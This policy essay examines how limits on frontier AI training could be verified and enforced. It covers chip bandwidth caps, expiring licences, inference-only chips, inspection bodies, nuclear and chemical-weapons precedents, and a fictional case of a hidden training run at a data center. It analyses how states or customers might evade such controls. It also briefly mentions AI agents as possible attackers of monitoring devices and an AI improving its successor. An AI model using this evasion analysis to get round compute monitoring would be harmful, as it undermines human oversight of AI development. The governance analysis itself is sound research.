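Training needs far more data traffic between groups of chips than inference does, so an authority could allow fast links within small groups but only a slow link out of each group.

Suppose each group has 128 chips, as in Scher and Thiergart's example, and a link of one gigabit per second to the outside. A model with a trillion parameters (its weights) has about two terabytes of updates to exchange, at two bytes each:

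2 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10^9 bits per second = 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours

If the group used its chips' normal 400-gigabit links together, the exchange would take about a third of a second. A conventional training run with a step every 30 seconds would perform about 259,000 steps in 90 days. Over the slow link, the run could exchange updates only 486 times in that period.

Text needs very little bandwidth by comparison. If the group produced 100,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, its answers would use 3.2 megabits per second, or 0.3% of the link. Images and video would need more.

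Training methods that require less communication weaken this distinction. Suppose each group trains its own copy of the model for 500 steps before exchanging updates. At 30 seconds a step, that takes 4.2 hours, so a 4.4-hour exchange could run in the background and barely slow training. Compressing the updates to four bits per number would cut the exchange to 1.1 hours. Such methods can make training less effective, but a state trying to evade a treaty might accept that.

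The authority could respond by lowering the limit to 10 megabits per second, which would still leave room for the text. Even the compressed exchange would then take 4.6 days. But the limit would have to stay close to what honest customers need, so it would annoy any whose needs grew.

It would also have to cover memory. Training a trillion-parameter model commonly takes about 16 terabytes of memory, because the software stores corrections and running averages along with the weights. A group of 128 H100s has 10 terabytes, but 128 H200s have 18 and could hold a full copy of this data.

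Reinforcement learning is a harder case. A group that generates attempts at tasks sends out text and occasionally receives new weights. The one-gigabit link could deliver a complete new set about five times a day, so Tarn could still use Oakline's chips to generate attempts for T-7, though with somewhat outdated weights.

The limit also would not stop a group from training a smaller model by itself. In 90 days, 128 H100s could perform about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 4% of the EU's threshold but 40 times the level at which the MIRI draft treaty requires approval.

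Despite these gaps, bandwidth limits look like one of the better options for Oakline's part of Harrow Point. Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing technology would probably be enough. Inspectors would need physical access and would have to keep monitoring, but they wouldn't have to see anyone's code. They could watch the outside links of 79 groups and spend more of their time on Tarn's chips, which have to stay fully connected.

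### Licences that expire

An expiring licence works like prepaid electricity. The authority signs a file that permits a particular chip to perform, say, 10^21 operations. The chip checks the signature, counts its operations, and stops or slows down when it has used them up. The method is called offline licensing because someone can bring the next file on a disk, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection.

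At 40% utilisation, an H100 would use up a licence for 10^21 operations in about 29 days. A smuggled chip would therefore stop after about a month of continuous work unless its new owner could get another licence. The licence doesn't show what the chip computed, so the authority would need other evidence to decide whether to renew it.

The size of a licence determines how much computation a violator can do after the authority stops renewing it. If the authority stopped renewing Tarn's licences just after issuing them, Tarn's 35,000 chips could perform another 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the EU's threshold. With licences for one day's work, they could perform only about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, but lawful data centers would also shut down if the licensing office closed for a long weekend.

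Several parties could share control of the licences. A 2024 report publicised by the University of Cambridge suggested that particularly risky training runs should need several parties' consent, as with nuclear weapons, although its authors called their ideas exploratory. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

Expiring licences complicate this because governments enforce the rules by refusing to sign. Suppose five governments hold keys. If renewal takes four signatures, any two governments can shut the chips down by refusing. If it takes one, a single government friendly to a violator can keep the violator's chips running. If it takes three, any three governments can renew a licence and any three can block it. This is probably the fairest arrangement, though it assumes that the five would not vote in blocs.

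### Inference-only chips and the "hardwired pause"

The most ambitious restriction would replace chips that can train models with chips that are useful only for running them. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper that proposed using such chips to enforce a pause of about ten years in frontier training. Two of the researchers, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the plan to Nautilus.

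The United States and China would both have to want the pause, on the condition that each could confirm the other's compliance. Factories would stop making training-capable chips and make inference-only chips instead. Customers could keep using existing models, and the new chips might run only models that had met safety standards. Nobody could efficiently train a new model on these chips, so an AI system working to improve its successor would face the same obstacle as a human developer.

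The plan relies on the narrow supply chain for advanced chips. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, write that ASML depends on one German company, Zeiss, for its mirrors, and that only a few places supply refined rare earths and high-purity quartz. A few governments could therefore control what kinds of advanced chips reach the market.

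#### What an inference-only chip is

One type of chip would be a fairly general processor that restricts operations needed for training. This is difficult because training consists largely of the same matrix multiplications as inference. Designers would probably have to limit something else, such as how often new weights can be loaded or how quickly chips can exchange data. The claim is only that these chips would be impractical for training a frontier model, which is easier to achieve than making such training impossible.

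The other type has an approved model built into its circuits. *Hardwired*, a newsletter article, describes an existing example, the HC1 from the Toronto start-up Taalas, which has the weights of Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model permanently etched into it. According to company figures reported in the article, the chip produces about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200, and draws about 200 watts. AMD had acquired Taalas by August, according to a SiliconANGLE report cited in *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026).

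The HC1 shows that someone can manufacture a chip for a single model, but that model is small. At the same density, a trillion-parameter model would need about 125 of these chips. The HC1 also has some rewritable memory for adapters (small sets of extra weights), so its owner can still alter the model's behaviour somewhat. A chip that is good at inference may also be able to train models. The giant processors made by Cerebras, another company known for fast inference, can do both.

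Such chips are unattractive now because developers replace their best models so often. Eichengreen and colleagues expect a pause would make them more attractive, because each model would stay current for longer.

#### Existing chips

Inference-only replacements would take time to produce. In the meantime, authorities would register the existing training-capable chips and check that operators weren't using them for training. They would phase out the old chips as the replacements arrived. Some of the old chips could go to internationally governed "scientific preserves" for openly declared research.

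Fithian expects registration to work well because expensive equipment leaves a paper trail. A company that buys $10 million worth of computers, for example, will report them to the tax authorities to claim deductions. This is a good argument for ordinary companies, but it doesn't apply to a defence ministry or a smuggler's front company.

The paper warns that a pause may not last unless the census is comprehensive enough. A census that found 99% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips Epoch counted would still miss about 200,000. Those chips would be hard to gather in one place, but at a failure rate of 5% a year, about 60% of a hidden stockpile would still work after ten years.

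#### Could it last ten years?

Fithian bases his case for detection on scale. He estimates that training GPT-6 Astra used more than 100,000 chips at Stargate Abilene for four to six months. A cheat would have to run that many chips while pretending to do something else. He admits that the verification tools are still in development, but argues that they don't have to catch small violations.

That argument weakens as training becomes more efficient. The table shows how many chips of the same type it would take to repeat a 100,000-chip run in the same time.

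| Yearly efficiency gain | After five years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 40,000 | 16,000 |
| 1.5-fold | 13,000 | 1,700 |
| 2-fold | 3,100 | 98 |
| 3-fold | 410 | 2 |

Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide 5,000 chips. If so, a repeat of the Astra run would stay too big to hide for ten years only if efficiency grew by less than about 35% a year. But everyone would still have Astra, so a cheat would want to surpass it. If that took ten times as much computing, a ten-year pause could withstand efficiency gains of about 70% a year. Both rates are well below the threefold annual gain that Scher and colleagues use as their historical estimate.

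Eichengreen and colleagues acknowledge that the length of the pause depends partly on efficiency, and say it could last "a decade or more". Progress would probably slow if researchers had fewer chips for experiments. But it could slow less if the scientific preserves allowed work on training methods, so the rules for those sites might matter as much as the design of the chips. A ten-year pause seems possible if such research is strictly limited, but unlikely otherwise.

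#### Other objections

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes a general problem with pauses. If computing capacity keeps growing while models stay the same, a country that secretly resumes training can reach the frozen frontier sooner than it could have at the start. The hardwired pause partly solves this because the added chips couldn't train models. However, they could still generate attempts for reinforcement learning if they accepted new weights. If that took 60% of a run's computing, as assumed for T-7, a cheat would need training-capable chips for only the other 40%. Chips with a fixed model would mostly prevent this.

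A pause in training also wouldn't stop AI from becoming more capable. *Beyond Training* suggests that, with heavier inference, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training might take only 10^24. Meanwhile, factories would be producing more and more chips for inference. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that if dangerous systems already exist, authorities have to govern inference instead. Chips that run only approved models would help, provided the approved models were safe.

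The paper also warns that the developers of the approved models could become privileged monopolists. Holliday thinks the hardest part may be political will. On 30 November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, so the two countries probably have to reach an agreement. If China refused, he would support resuming development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

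This disagreement is mostly about whether China would accept an agreement and how long safety research needs. Designing a better chip can't answer either question, though it might make an agreement easier to sign.

### How soon each device could be ready

Most of the expectations in the table come from a 2024 report by Scher and Thiergart, who concluded that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research and development.

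| Device | Readiness | Can it be added to installed chips? | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power meters | Meters available; analysis still in research | Yes | Years for reliable analysis |
| Network monitors | Traffic counters available; full version is design only | Yes, except the strongest versions | Years for the full version |
| Cameras and seals | Available | Yes | Immediate, given access |
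| Attestation | Basic version available; unproven against states | Only if the chip has the feature | Minimal versions soon; longer for secure ones |
| Secure processor (FlexHEG) | Design only | Yes, in one version | Under two years to design and test |
| Bandwidth limits | Parts available; complete system is design only | Yes | Minor changes, no firm date |
| Expiring licences | Design only | Perhaps, with new firmware or a secure processor | Unclear |
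| Inference-only chips | Single-model chip available; general version is design only | No, they replace existing chips | Unclear |

The two-year estimate for a secure processor is for how long the work would take, so the device isn't necessarily ready just because two years have passed since then. Baker and colleagues recommend funding, pilot projects and attacks by hired testers to find out what works. A domestic authority could begin with meters, cameras and traffic counters in one hall at Harrow Point, and learn how often they gave false alarms before anybody depended on them.

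### Hidden access and remote shutdown

A foreign government might use a monitoring device to steal secrets or to switch off a country's AI systems during a crisis. These fears are reasonable because a device that can read a chip's memory or stop it from running would be a valuable target for spies, criminals and perhaps AI agents. China's complaint about Nvidia's H20 shows that such fears can affect chip sales even before any monitoring system exists.

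The risk of remote shutdown depends on the design. An optical tap that only splits off a copy of the light cannot send commands to the chips. Inspectors can set a bandwidth limit by hand and seal the equipment, which restricts the chips without letting anyone shut them down remotely. With licences, whoever controls renewal can stop the chips. A state worried about shutdown should therefore accept meters, taps and fixed limits long before it accepts licences.

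Hidden access is harder to rule out. Baker and colleagues propose open, carefully vetted designs for the security features, so that experts from every country can look for flaws. But publishing a design doesn't prove that the factory followed it, so someone has to scan the finished hardware and compare its layout with the design. Baker and colleagues list doing this reliably as another open problem.

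Examining chips this closely may also destroy them. If 1% of the chips in a batch had a hidden change that a scan could recognise, inspectors would have to take apart about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding one. Losing 300 H100s would cost over $9 million, compared with $30,000 for 300 monitoring devices at $100 each. This difference in cost is a strong argument for putting the trusted functions in a small separate device and leaving the AI chip untrusted.

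A small device would also be easier to manufacture jointly. Engineers from both countries could supervise the production line together, or each country could make its own monitors and install them alongside the other's. A simple monitor wouldn't need the most advanced factories, so China could make one without TSMC. Two monitors would make it harder for either country to falsify the record alone, but either monitor could still leak secrets. The country that owned the data center would want every outgoing message to pass through equipment it controlled and the other side had inspected.

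## Who would do the monitoring, and what follows a violation

A meter on Oakline's racks is useful only if somebody reads it, has the right to ask about an unusual reading, and can order the chips shut down if the answer is unsatisfactory. A government could give this job to its own regulator. For an agreement between states, the main alternatives are a joint body run by the United States and China, or an international agency like those for nuclear and chemical weapons.

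| | National regulator | Joint US–China secretariat | International agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | Demands records, enters sites, fines companies, stops runs | Only what both governments grant; each enforces on its own soil | Only what each member accepts; refers violations to a council |
| Staff (rough guess) | 200 for 50 large sites | 100 for 40 sites | Several hundred |
| Access to secrets | Broad for companies, doubtful for the military | Narrow and agreed in advance | Probably narrowest, as inspectors come from many states |
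| Main weak point | No authority abroad | Either side can block it or leave | Powerful members can shield themselves |

### Three possible monitors

#### A national regulator

A national regulator is the easiest of the three to set up because courts and police already exist to enforce its orders. It could demand Mill Lane's customer list, visit the building and order the operator to stop a run. Surprise visits may need legal preparation. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses them entry, although they can get one without proof of a specific violation. A law on AI clusters should provide for warrants within hours, or an operator could gain a day by refusing.

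The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. Placing two inspectors at each of 50 large data centers would take 100 people, and the necessary analysts, testers and lawyers might double that. Hiring them would be hard, since people who can interpret training logs can probably earn much more at the companies they would be inspecting.

A national regulator's authority ends at the border. President Trump said on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build data centers abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If he carries this out, a US regulator will have authority over more American clusters, but it still could not enter a foreign company's site in Malaysia. A government that sees its AI developers as assets in a race also has a reason to regulate them leniently,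 so a rival government would not trust its regulator's findings.

#### A joint secretariat

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, outlined a joint monitoring body in War on the Rocks in August 2026. In his example, the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and accept monitoring. Each country legally requires its laboratories, cloud providers and cluster operators to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed technical secretariat receives a narrow set of these records, compares them with chip inventories, and requests managed access if something looks wrong. The two governments agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences will be.

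The agreement would provide warning without capping anyone's capabilities, which makes it a smaller request than a halt. It would also need a fairly small staff. If two countries each declared 20 sites, and teams of six visited each site four times a year for five days, the visits would take 4,800 inspector-days a year. If each inspector spent 150 days a year in the field, this would require 32 inspectors, plus the people who analyse the records.

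The New START treaty between the United States and Russia shows how monitoring between two governments can end. It allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year of the other's nuclear forces, but inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. A joint AI secretariat would likewise stop working as soon as either government recalled its staff, so both would presumably keep spying on each other as a precaution.

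#### An international agency

An international agency could inspect sites in countries that host a lot of chips but belong to neither camp. It would also give smaller states a say. But its inspection teams would include nationals of more countries, which would give operators more reason to hide information unrelated to compliance.

China has proposed an international AI body, but it apparently would not carry out inspections. Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reported in November 2025 that President Xi Jinping wanted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation to set governance rules and boost cooperation. The United States has rejected efforts to regulate AI through international bodies.

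### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some tremors. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year, and the United States wanted seven. According to War on the Rocks, the numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government was willing to accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspectors.

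A simple calculation suggests that the test-ban negotiators should have focused on how to choose sites rather than on the number of visits. Suppose seismographs left 50 unexplained tremors a year and one of them was a nuclear test. Three visits to randomly chosen sites would have a 6% chance of finding it, and seven would have a 14% chance. Better information about which tremors were suspicious would have helped far more than four extra visits. Negotiators of an AI agreement should first settle who chooses the sites and what inspectors may know in advance, and then negotiate the number of visits.

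Daley also draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to explain how opponents can use a real technical doubt to defeat an agreement. A country can muffle the seismic signal of a nuclear test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed that this method would work about as well as it could, and treated any remaining chance of cheating as reason enough to reject the ban. Supporters stressed how hard the method would be to carry out. In an AI negotiation, opponents could raise the same kind of doubt about training spread over many small clusters.

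Daley proposes testing such claims before anyone has a treaty position to defend. Both sides would agree on what a hypothetical cheater could do, independent teams would repeat the tests, and a trusted panel would publish the results but not the methods. The results wouldn't settle how much risk is acceptable, but they would make it harder to dispute the same facts at every meeting.

### What nuclear inspectors learned

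The IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, aims to detect the diversion of 8 kg of plutonium, roughly the amount needed for a first bomb, and to do so within about a month if the material is ready for use in a weapon. An AI agreement would need a similar numerical target, such as detecting an undeclared training run of 10^25 FLOP within 30 days, because without one nobody could tell whether the inspectors were doing well.

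Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings at the site they were inspecting. The agency later developed an additional protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places, usually at 24 hours' notice and sometimes at two hours' notice if they are already on site. The same problem could arise at an AI campus, where inspectors allowed to enter only the declared hall could easily miss an undeclared one.

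The IAEA is a worse model for enforcement. The nuclear treaty does not oblige its five recognised weapon states to open their military programmes, so the agency mostly inspects countries that have promised not to build bombs. An AI agency would have to start with the two countries that have the most powerful models. The IAEA can report serious violations to the UN Security Council, where both countries hold a veto.

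### Managed access at chemical plants

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member can ask for a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country, and must let it inside the site's perimeter within 108 hours after it arrives.

The host can protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. It may cover equipment, log off computers, limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals, or have inspectors choose a few rooms at random. If it keeps something closed, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying.

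Much of this would work in a data center. An operator could cover other tenants' screens, let inspectors choose 20 of 200 racks, and have a network monitor report only whether traffic exceeded the limit. But the 12-hour and 108-hour periods add up to five days, and an operator can stop a training run in seconds. Under an AI agreement, inspectors would need the list of running jobs within about an hour of the request, and earlier hashes of the logs to compare it with.

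No state is publicly known to have ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A government that requests one is publicly accusing another, and may be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing. A 1998 US law also weakens these inspections by letting the president refuse one that may threaten national security. Routine visits to randomly chosen sites seem a better basis for an AI agreement because no one has to accuse anyone. Challenge inspections could be a backup.

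### When proof of compliance helps an attacker

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have tried to explain why arms control is so rare even though arms races are expensive for everyone in them. According to War on the Rocks, they argue that a state has to see enough of its rival to judge compliance, but the same access may reveal weaknesses that the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. An agreement therefore needs enough transparency to reassure one side without endangering the other, and for many weapons no level of transparency does both.

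Monitoring is hardest when satellites and other outside sources aren't enough and inspectors have to enter places where permitted and forbidden work happen side by side. Missile silos are fairly easy to monitor because they are large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else. Biological weapons are much harder, since the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological agent. Daley puts AI clusters in between. The building is easy to see, but its chips may serve chatbot customers, intelligence analysts and a forbidden training run in the same week.

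Suppose inspectors visit Stonefort, a fictional defence ministry's cluster, to count its 40,000 chips. On the way to the racks, they can see which substation feeds the hall, whether it has a second power line, and how much backup cooling there is. Someone planning to bomb or sabotage the site would want the same information. Repeated visits would also show how often the hardware fails and how quickly the ministry could assemble computing power in an emergency.

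The fear that inspectors will spy has some basis in experience. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the UN weapons inspectors' mission in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. A defence ministry that remembers this will assume that some inspectors also work for a foreign intelligence service.

### Separating the compliance signal from other secrets

In War on the Rocks, Daley proposes a design rule called filterability. Under this rule, a monitoring system should separate the information needed to judge compliance from everything else, rather than rely only on inspectors' promises to ignore the rest. It should also let the inspected country check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on.

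Filtering a series of answers is harder than filtering one. If the secretariat learns only whether run T-7 exceeded a certain number of operations, a single yes or no reveals little. But if it could ask ten times, choosing each number based on the previous answer, it could narrow the range of possible sizes for the run to about a thousandth of the original. The parties would therefore have to fix the questions in advance and limit how often anyone may ask them. Daley also wants the designers to test what an adversary could learn by combining the answers with satellite images, job advertisements and published papers. The inspected state has to worry about old data too, because future AI systems may extract more from it.

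Researchers have measured and reduced this kind of leakage in six limited verification tasks. Daley says it is "conjecture" whether the approach would work for large clusters against a hostile state. No agreement can control what intelligence agencies infer from other sources.

He also expects these problems to make each other worse. A state that fears spying will restrict access, which leaves its rival less certain. Domestic opponents of the agreement will then demand stronger proof, which requires more access and revives the fear of spying. Better AI analysis makes both detection and spying easier. This warning seems right, though it applies more to visits than to simple devices. A sealed traffic counter collects no information about the substation, which is a reason to use devices for routine monitoring and keep visits for cases that devices can't resolve.

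### The institutions of MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues would put an Executive Council in charge of their proposed halt. The United States and China would be its first members, and the council could later add other states with significant power over AI development. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and verification. Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that fewer governments have to agree when the rules need changing.

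The draft expressly supports the two powers' independent efforts to check each other, so they would not have to rely on the technical body. It assigns the search for existing chips to intelligence and law-enforcement agencies in the member countries. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, but fewer inspections would be needed as the chips' secure monitoring features improved.

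If a two-member council needs both votes to make a decision, the accused government can block any finding against itself. If one vote is enough, either government could shut down the other's data centers on suspicion. One option is to have experts from both sides and some third countries make the technical findings, and let each government decide for itself how to respond. Whatever the voting rules, an agreement between two nuclear powers probably depends on each side's fear of what the other would do next.

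The halt would last until conditions were no longer catastrophically dangerous. The drafters suggest, for instance, that AI safety research should first have several years of success. They accept that there is no political will for the full agreement, so they also describe a staged version that begins with measures to build confidence and transparency.

### Would either government agree?

MIRI argues for a treaty on the grounds that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable, and that one country can't remove the risk by stopping alone. Daley makes a more modest case based on a shared interest in avoiding surprise, but admits that this interest may not exist. If a lead in AI could become permanent, the leading country would have little reason to join a scheme that warned the others.

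The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American think tank, objects to the comparison with arms control. It argues that AI is a general-purpose capability and that the rivalry is over industrial inputs such as chips, factories, talent and energy. Arms control was built to count and cap weapons. The objection is strong against a treaty that tries to limit how capable a country's AI may become, but weaker against Daley's version, which only asks states to declare large training runs, because inspectors can count chips even if they can't measure capability.

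Gladstone AI, an American company that advises on AI security, also considers a treaty with China unlikely, mainly because it doubts that Washington could trust or check Beijing's promises. The Institute for Progress sees this kind of doubt as a reason to develop verification first, so that leaders who later want an agreement have some way to check it. That seems sensible, since much of the equipment would also help with export controls and domestic rules in the meantime. An international group of scientists did something similar for nuclear testing, spending two decades testing ways to detect explosions before these methods became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI is moving too fast for that timetable, so Daley suggests short rounds of tests that each country could start on its own.

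After the September summit with Xi in Washington, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and claimed it led China by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

The evidence for Beijing's refusal is more indirect. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes Trump as saying that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Chinese statements about the summits mention safety risks and human control but, as news outlets report them, include no offer to slow down.

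### The US–China dialogue

At the September summit, the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence". In a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House also announced a channel for AI incidents and promised another exchange by November.

Experts interviewed by VOA disagreed about what should trigger a message. The China specialist Paul Triolo thought a likely trigger was an AI agent getting unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The attack on Hugging Face, an American company, would count under Triolo's test but probably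 not under Chan's, and the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal would count under neither.

Before the next meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported this on 10 November. Six days later, the Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access to chips, which China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed.

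Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account, in which Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. The following day, two American accounts went further:

- Bessent said that both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.
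- Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ reported that he gave no details of what they would contain, when negotiations would take place, or how the two countries would apply them.

The military agreement is also vague. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. They also haven't said what counts as a major operation. Monitoring data centers wouldn't help much, because the agreement concerns what commanders do with a finished model.

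Trump's announcement of guardrails is hard to reconcile with his speech at the Shenzhen summit, where, according to Interfax-Ukraine, he opposed any form of "globalist" regulation that would control or restrain the technology. He may have meant that two governments can agree on rules he wouldn't accept from an international body.

None of these accounts reports an agreement between the two governments to declare data centers or chips, limit training runs or allow inspections. The dialogue reported so far covers incidents, testing practices and military decisions, but not facilities. An incident channel could still help prepare for monitoring facilities, since each government would need technical staff who can describe an incident to the other without revealing too much. The next chance to expand the dialogue is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, where Sky News Arabia reports that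 Trump and Xi plan to meet again.

### A suspected violation at Harrow Point

Suppose a domestic authority applies the illustrative filing rules at Harrow Point, where Oakline rents 10,000 H100s. One Oakline customer has 3,000 of them and declares its work as inference, but it has been training a model for 60 days and plans to exceed 10^25 FLOP without filing a notice. At 40% utilisation, its chips perform about 10^23 FLOP a day.

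| Day | Step | What happens | FLOP so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anomaly | Traffic counters show all 3,000 chips exchanging data at regular intervals | 6.2 × 10^24 |
| 1 | Request for explanation | The authority asks Oakline for the job list and the customer's account, within 72 hours | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| 4 | Reply | The customer says that it serves one very large model | 6.6 × 10^24 |
| 5 | Short-notice inspection | Inspectors arrive, list the running jobs and copy some of the weights twice, ten minutes apart | 6.7 × 10^24 |
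| 7 | Provisional finding | The two copies differ, so the chips are training | 6.9 × 10^24 |
| 7 | Powering down | The operator saves the state of the job and stops the 3,000 chips | 6.9 × 10^24 |
| 30 | Final finding | The authority confirms the breach after hearing the customer | 6.9 × 10^24 |

The customer's explanation on day 4 has some basis, since a large model does run across several chips. But serving customers would not usually require 3,000 chips to exchange data in sync. Without the request for an explanation, the inspectors might not have known which claim to test.

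On day 7, inspectors should have the operator save the model to encrypted drives before anyone cuts the power. A chip's memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so cutting it first may destroy the best evidence of what the customer was training. The drives should open only with keys from both the authority and the customer. The authority shouldn't shut down the whole building, because Tarn's 35,000 chips were not involved in the violation and stopping them would cost about $1.7 million a day in rent.

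The final finding has to judge each company separately. The customer hid a run, so it would face the penalty for a false report. If Oakline passed on a declaration that looked honest and answered on time, it might only have to check its large customers more carefully. If Oakline knew about the hidden run, the authority could bar it from buying new chips.

#### If the site were in China

Under a joint secretariat, the Chinese government would ask for the explanation, and American inspectors would accompany Chinese ones to the site. Chinese officials would have to stop the chips, because foreign inspectors could not order it. If they refused, the United States could impose only the consequences the agreement allowed. War on the Rocks suggests graduated consequences, such as more inspections or the suspension of reciprocal market access. Scher and colleagues would begin with diplomacy and economic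 sanctions, and leave open other means of disrupting the work if those failed. Between nuclear powers, a cyberattack or a strike on a data center could do more harm than the training run it was meant to stop, so governments would also need to rule out some responses in advance.

Cutting off the supply of chips would be a slow penalty. The record for computing capacity at one site has been doubling every seven months. At that rate, a record-sized site that got no new chips would take 14 months to fall to a quarter of the new record, and its existing chips would still work. The threat is also a weak deterrent against a country that expects little from foreign suppliers. Washington already withholds Nvidia's best chips from China. The most advanced one that China can buy with a licence is the H200, and Bessent says that China has ordered few of them while it builds its own industry.

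### False accusations

When most sites are honest, most alarms will be false, even with good instruments. If an authority checks 100 declared sites every month and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, it will get about 12 false alarms a year. If one site cheats every two years and the authority always catches it, 24 of every 25 alarms will be false. The first response to an alarm should therefore be a private question that the operator can answer in an afternoon.

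Each step has more serious consequences than the last. Stopping the 3,000 chips at Oakline costs about $144,000 a day, or $3.3 million by the time of the final finding. If the customer is found innocent, the authority should reimburse that cost. That would make officials more careful and operators more willing to stop when asked.

Governments make the same mistakes, with more serious results. In August 1997, American officials suspected that Russia had conducted a nuclear test near its Arctic test site, but the signal came from an earthquake under the Kara Sea. Other countries can at least examine a seismograph record. An accusation based on an informant or an intercepted message is harder to answer, because the accuser will not want to reveal the source. A joint secretariat should use such tips to decide what to investigate, but never treat them as evidence enough for a finding.

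A state could also knowingly make a baseless accusation to halt a rival's data centers or see inside them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Executive Council can stop a challenge inspection by a three-quarters vote if it considers the request frivolous or abusive. If a request proves to have been an abuse, the council can also consider making the accuser pay. An agreement between only two states could not rely on such a vote, but it could limit each side to a few challenges a year, so that a frivolous challenge would use up one the state might need later.

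### Detection that comes too late

At Harrow Point, the authority stopped the run before it reached 10^25 FLOP. The run would have reached that level on day 37. If the authority had first sent a request with a month's deadline and then inspected a week later, it would have acted too late.

International enforcement has been far slower. Opponents of Iran's government revealed the uranium enrichment site at Natanz in August 2002, and the UN Security Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006. If frontier training compute kept growing fivefold a year, it would grow more than 600-fold over a delay that long. Diplomats had time because uranium enrichment takes years, but a developer can copy a finished model in hours, and switching off the cluster afterwards won't remove the copies. A system that detects the training run only after the model has been copied provides information but no warning,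 according to War on the Rocks.

A state could also break an agreement openly. With 100,000 H100s that had been serving customers legally, it could perform 10^25 FLOP in three days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of leaving AI chips in service. If governments instead scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. The drafters chose the milder version so that people could go on using existing AI, and they rely on strong verification and quick enforcement to compensate. Governments would need to agree on the first response beforehand, because three days leaves little time to negotiate one.

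### States outside the agreement

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next developer might need a couple of years. The two countries could therefore begin alone, but others would soon need to join. To attract them, the draft offers security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure. It also provides for export controls and sanctions against states that stay out.

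Chip suppliers could follow the model of nuclear trade and sell large clusters only to countries that accept monitoring. Since 1992, the main nuclear suppliers have generally required non-nuclear-weapon states to accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear activities before selling them reactors or fuel. A similar rule for chips would work well for Malaysia, which depends on imports, but badly for a country that makes its own chips. Suppliers also make exceptions for friendly countries, as they did in 2008 when they gave India a waiver although it had tested nuclear weapons and never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

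Smaller countries may object even if they don't intend to cheat, because they would be opening their data centers under rules that Washington and Beijing could change without them. Giving other countries seats on the technical body would require only a small concession from the two powers and would give those countries some reason to trust its findings.

### Monitoring turned to other purposes

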